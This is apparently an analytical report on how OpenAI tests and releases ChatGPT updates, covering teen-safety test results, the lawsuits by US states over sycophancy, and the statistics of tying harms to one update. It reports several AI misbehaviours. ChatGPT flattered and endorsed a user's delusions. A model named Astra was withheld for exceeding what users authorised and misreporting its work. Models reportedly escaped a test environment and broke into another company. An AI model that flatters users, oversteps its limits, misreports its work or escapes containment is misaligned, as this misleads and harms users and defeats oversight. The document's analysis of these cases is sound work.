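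Testing immediately before and after a change gives better evidence about that change. Raj describes such a test in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. The Common Sense Media Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts around the August 2026 launch of a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI had promised stronger protections, including alerts to parents about high-risk conversations.

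Clinical experts had identified 201 prompts for which the chatbot should suggest help in a crisis. The institute found that such suggestions became less common after the launch:

| Share of responses that included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any medical resource | 77% | 74% |

If the institute collected one response to each prompt before the launch and one after, the falls in the first two rows are statistically significant, with z values of about 2.2 and 2.1. The fall in the last row could easily be due to chance.

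The institute also tested more than a dozen newly linked teen and parent accounts and received no alerts within an hour, despite explicit statements about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI said accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. The institute replied that it had tested accounts linked for longer as well, and it stood by its findings.

OpenAI's August card reported a more favourable result, with no statistically significant difference between the new models and GPT-5.5 on its tests for users under 18. Both results could be right, because OpenAI counted replies that broke its rules, while the institute checked whether the chatbot offered help. A reply can follow the rules and still leave out the hotline. OpenAI also changed the default model that month, so the new model may have caused some of the decline, regardless of any effect from the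 new teen features.

### The case for fast updates

Not every quick change is dangerous. The October 2025 update was small by most definitions, and if OpenAI's figures are right, it prevented many bad responses. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal thinking each week. If the company had held the update until the addendum was ready, users would have spent another 24 days with a model that handled such conversations worse.

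Developers also find some problems only after release, however well they test. If OpenAI had also required a months-long review before withdrawing a model, HH would have stayed in use for much longer. It makes sense to let a company return to an earlier version at once, provided it knows how that version behaves.

New training is different, because an update designed to fix one problem can cause another. The new Luna was meant to flatter users less, but it made more mistakes. The benefits of speed are therefore a reason to make tests faster and run them automatically on every candidate, but a weak reason to skip them. In an emergency, a developer could release a fix after a shorter set of tests and finish the rest within days. A change in the length or tone of answers can usually wait until all the tests are done.

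### Whether OpenAI has blocked a small update

There appears to be no public case of OpenAI stopping a small chatbot update before release because of how the model behaved. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini that had already reached users, after monitoring detected more content flags. That episode shows that OpenAI can reverse a small update quickly, but it had promised to block updates with behaviour problems before release.

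The nearest case involves a larger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release to the public in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off in which the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning it kept working when it ran into difficulty, but did not stay within its limits reliably enough.

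OpenAI let one behaviour outweigh an improvement in another, as it had promised it could. A month later, it made the opposite decision on Luna. The stakes differ because Astra can cause damage directly by taking actions on a computer, while a chatbot that makes more factual errors mostly harms people who believe it. OpenAI also made the Astra decision at a time of intense attention to AI agents, after its models had escaped a test environment that summer and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

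OpenAI has since described a stricter process for its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, says that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. The post is about frontier models and does not say whether a change to the tone of a free chatbot would need the same approval.

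OpenAI may well have rejected small updates without telling anyone, since developers discard many candidates and have little reason to announce each one. But it could publish how many it rejected because of their behaviour, and which limits they exceeded, without revealing how it trains its models. For each update it releases, it could state in advance how much accuracy it is prepared to lose, so that a drop like Luna's would clearly pass or fail.

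## What the law requires and what the lawsuits allege

OpenAI can change its own release rules at any time, but it has to obey the law. California and the European Union have passed laws covering the most capable AI models. Like the companies' safety frameworks, these laws focus largely on catastrophic risks. State attorneys general have instead sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, which applies regardless of how capable a model is.

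### A change of tone under the AI laws

A developer might retrain a popular chatbot to be warmer and more agreeable without changing its skills. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the laws in California and the EU, so it shows how one company interprets its duties, though a regulator or court could interpret them differently.

The update would probably not require a new safety report under OpenAI's reading, because a change in tone would not normally count as a material change in capabilities.

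It is less clear how the rules on harmful manipulation would apply. OpenAI's definition covers only strategic distortion of people's behaviour, and a developer could argue that unplanned flattery isn't strategic. A regulator could reply that a more agreeable chatbot is better at influencing people, so the change of tone is also a change in capability. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence for this, as they found that sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were right.

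The threshold for severe harm is also hard to apply, because OpenAI's definition includes more than 50 deaths from one incident. If 51 people died after separate conversations with a chatbot running the same faulty update, the developer would probably count 51 incidents, but a critic could argue that the release was a single incident.

### The same change under consumer-protection law

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act applies to anyone who offers a good or service, as the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI explains. It applies no matter how capable a product is or whether a change to it counts as a new model. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, and an omission can be enough. Florida also argues that a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid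 and that the benefits do not outweigh.

The Act would therefore apply to the warmer chatbot from the day of its release, but releasing it would not necessarily break the law. The developer would risk liability if it advertised honest advice while knowing that the update had made the model less honest. Leaving the update unannounced could make its position worse, because users can't easily avoid a change they haven't heard about. But a court would also have to weigh the update's benefits, and the developer could point out that many people like a warmer chatbot.

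A company that wilfully breaks the Act faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. "Wilfully" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The dispute over what OpenAI's testers noticed before it released HH, the April 2025 update, therefore matters legally. If the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had already identified the sycophancy, as the Times reported, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it did not know. Even on OpenAI's milder account, a state could argue that the company should have known, since its Model Spec warned against sycophancy.

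The size of the penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. Florida claims ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and one violation for each of a million users would mean a penalty of up to $10 billion. Counting one violation per misleading advertisement would give a far smaller sum.

Florida also relies on product liability, the law on defective goods. It argues that ChatGPT's design is defective partly because OpenAI could have used a safer one. When an update causes harm, the version it replaced is an obvious candidate for the safer design, because the developer already has it. This argument would be weaker for HH, because the version OpenAI restored was reportedly sycophantic too.

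### The letter of December 2025

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot output. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), they warned that giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a chatbot validate users' doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive acts. Their source was OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 about the failed update.

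Critics used OpenAI's candour as evidence against it. Other companies may decide to publish less after a failure, which would be a loss, since much of what outsiders know about HH comes from OpenAI's post.

The attorneys general listed 16 safeguards and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The table compares some of them with OpenAI's handling of HH.

| Safeguard requested | OpenAI's handling of the April 2025 update |
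|---|---|
| Test for harmful sycophantic output before release | No sycophancy test in the deployment process |
| Commit publicly to releasing safety results before rollouts | No system card |
| Separate revenue optimization from safety decisions | Released the version with a better return rate despite testers' concerns |
| Use recall procedures with a proven record | Withdrew the update within days, but restored a version that was reportedly sycophantic |
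| Notify exposed users promptly and directly | Explained the problem in public posts |

Separating revenue from safety decisions might not have stopped HH, because the measure in its favour was how often people came back rather than how much they paid. Publishing results before rollouts would go further than OpenAI's recent practice of publishing reports on the same day.

The letter's definition of delusional output is too broad because it includes anything false or likely to mislead. Read literally, the request to notify users would cover any factual error that might harm someone. A company could hardly send that many notices, and few people would read them.

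The letter's signatories warned that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing law. They cited consumer protection and product liability law, as well as state laws on children's online services, such as Maryland's requirement that companies assess the impact of these services and Vermont's duty of care towards children. These state laws apply to the service rather than the model's capabilities, so a change of tone could matter under them. It is unclear whether each change would require a new assessment.

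### Florida's allegations

Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier named several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants. His ten claims, all under Florida law, include deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking regardless of truth or safety, because longer use provides training data, sells subscriptions and raises the company's valuation. Its main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the state, ChatGPT told him he needed the paid version to develop his theory, and he bought it immediately. Steven Adler later examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

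Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate users, whereas OpenAI describes it as an unintended result of training. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence, because "yes" may often have been the right answer. The public record of the April 2025 update better supports a lesser charge, that OpenAI valued how often users came back and accepted the resulting risk of flattery. That might be enough for Florida under the "should have known" standard.

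The state's most detailed criticism of OpenAI's testing is about GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and launched the model after Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If this is true, it weakens the argument that treating an update as a major release would guarantee a thorough review.

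Florida alleges that OpenAI did not mention in its advertisements that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and did not warn people about self-harm and dependence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's website did carry a small warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which partly answers these allegations. But someone who reads that warning might expect only small errors, such as an occasional wrong date, and not realize that the chatbot could endorse their delusions.

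Florida claims direct knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but has not confirmed first-hand. Many of these allegations come from news articles and private plaintiffs' lawsuits, so a story that appears in several complaints may have only one source.

Florida is seeking damages, civil penalties and a permanent order against the practices it describes, including offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". The order could cover small updates, but only if the court decided that adequate testing includes testing them. The privacy group EPIC emphasises in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that existing consumer-protection law has no exemption for AI. A court would still have to work out what that law requires of a company that changes its product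 every few weeks.

### Eight more states and OpenAI's response

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Reuters called this the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company so far, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Five of the eight states had signed the December letter, according to the signatory list in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes them as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI.

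Arizona alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", and that this design draws people in to maximise the time they spend on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. "Uniquely" is hard to defend, because Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency in models from several developers. Arizona could still argue that OpenAI should have told users about the tendency, however common it is.

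Idaho links disclosure to engagement more directly. According to Common Dreams, its attorney general, Raúl Labrador, claims that OpenAI's assurances about safety led people to trust and rely on ChatGPT more, which increased engagement and revenue. On this theory, OpenAI gained from the assurances whether or not it used engagement metrics to train the model.

The states want courts to change how ChatGPT operates, particularly with young people. They are also seeking penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Free Press Journal reports that the states also want to restrict the development of AI models that can improve themselves, but TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes this demand only to Arkansas. The demand has little to do with flattery,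 and a court could grant it without changing how OpenAI reviews a chatbot's tone.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. A spokesperson told reporters that no system can be perfect and that states should make rules for the whole industry rather than one company. The call for industry-wide rules is reasonable, since a judgment against OpenAI would not directly bind its competitors. But age protections do little for adults, and the remarks quoted by Common Dreams did not mention sycophancy or how OpenAI tests updates.

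OpenAI has made more specific legal arguments in private lawsuits over shootings. It asked a federal court to dismiss claims over a 2025 attack at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's violent threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

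OpenAI made both arguments in November 2026. A court considering a request to dismiss generally assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides whether the law would offer them a remedy. A ruling against OpenAI would let the cases continue, but it would not establish that ChatGPT had caused anyone's death. By late November, apparently none of the nine state cases had reached a judgment on the facts, and their allegations remain unproven.

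### Case reports and the April update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. By the time their investigation appeared in November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

These reports are valuable because they show what can happen. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion for weeks, which an average safety test score might hide. But the reports can't show how often such crises occur, because reporters learn only about people who come forward or whose families do. Dividing 50 by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would therefore give a tiny number that means little. The reports also lack a comparison group, so they can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without the chatbot.

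It is harder still to blame a particular update. HH was in general use for about four of the 133 days between the release of its predecessor, GG, on 27 March 2025 and the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August. Suppose that all 50 crises began in that period and that HH was no more dangerous than GG. About 1.5 of them would then be expected to begin under HH:

50 × 4/133 ≈ 1.5

If HH had instead tripled the daily risk, about 4 of the 50 cases would be expected to fall within its four days. But even if HH had made no difference, four or more would fall there by chance about 7% of the time, so 50 cases are too few to detect even a tripling of the risk reliably. Real crises also often develop over weeks, during which OpenAI may change the model.

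Florida's lawsuit blurs these versions in discussing the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. The state lists him among the people who used GPT-4o, then quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI made that admission about HH. The state dates Raine's death to the day of a talk by Altman and cites a recording of that talk from 15 April. Raine therefore died at least nine days before OpenAI began rolling out HH, which cannot have caused his death.

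An earlier version of GPT-4o may have contributed. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, the month GG replaced an older version. After his parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. That weakness might have affected every version he used, regardless of how flattering each one was.

Brooks is also suing, and his amended complaint, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), identifies GPT-4o as the defective product. OpenAI changed the model several times under that name, so the name is too broad for judging the company's review of any one update. It may still be precise enough for a court, if the court finds that every version Brooks used had the same defect.

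Even good statistics about an update might not settle an individual's case. Let RR be the rate of crises among people using the new version divided by the rate they would have had with the old one. If the update only adds cases, the share of crises under the new version that it caused is

(RR − 1)/RR

US civil courts generally require a plaintiff to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If an update raised the risk of a harm by 30%, it would have caused about 23% of the cases among people who used the updated model. That share passes one half only when the risk more than doubles, so an update could harm thousands of people without any of them being able to prove it from statistics alone. A person's own chat transcript may provide stronger evidence.

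Florida can partly avoid this problem because its deceptive practices claim does not require tracing a particular death to a particular update. The state has to show that OpenAI's conduct was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. To win damages for physical or psychological harm, it would still have to prove what caused that harm.

### What OpenAI's records could show

OpenAI may hold much better evidence than the public has, and a court can order it to hand over records that outside researchers cannot get. The most basic would be a log of which model version and system prompt produced each reply. An investigator could use it to check whether someone's conversations changed after an update or had already been going wrong for months.

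The records of the April 2025 A/B test would be especially useful because OpenAI assigned the versions at random. If OpenAI kept the conversations, it could now search them for signs of distress, which it did not do at the time, and compare the groups. The test may have been too small to reveal a rare harm, but it could still show whether HH endorsed delusions more often. The rollback also allows a comparison, because free users got the older version back before paying users did, but it is weaker evidence because the two groups differ in other ways.

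If OpenAI kept the old models, it could also send them the messages from a plaintiff's transcript and compare the replies from HH, GG and an earlier version. The test would need to include the person's stored memories, and OpenAI would need to run it many times because replies vary by chance. The results could show whether the harmful replies came mainly from one update or were common to every version, but not what the person would have done after a different reply.
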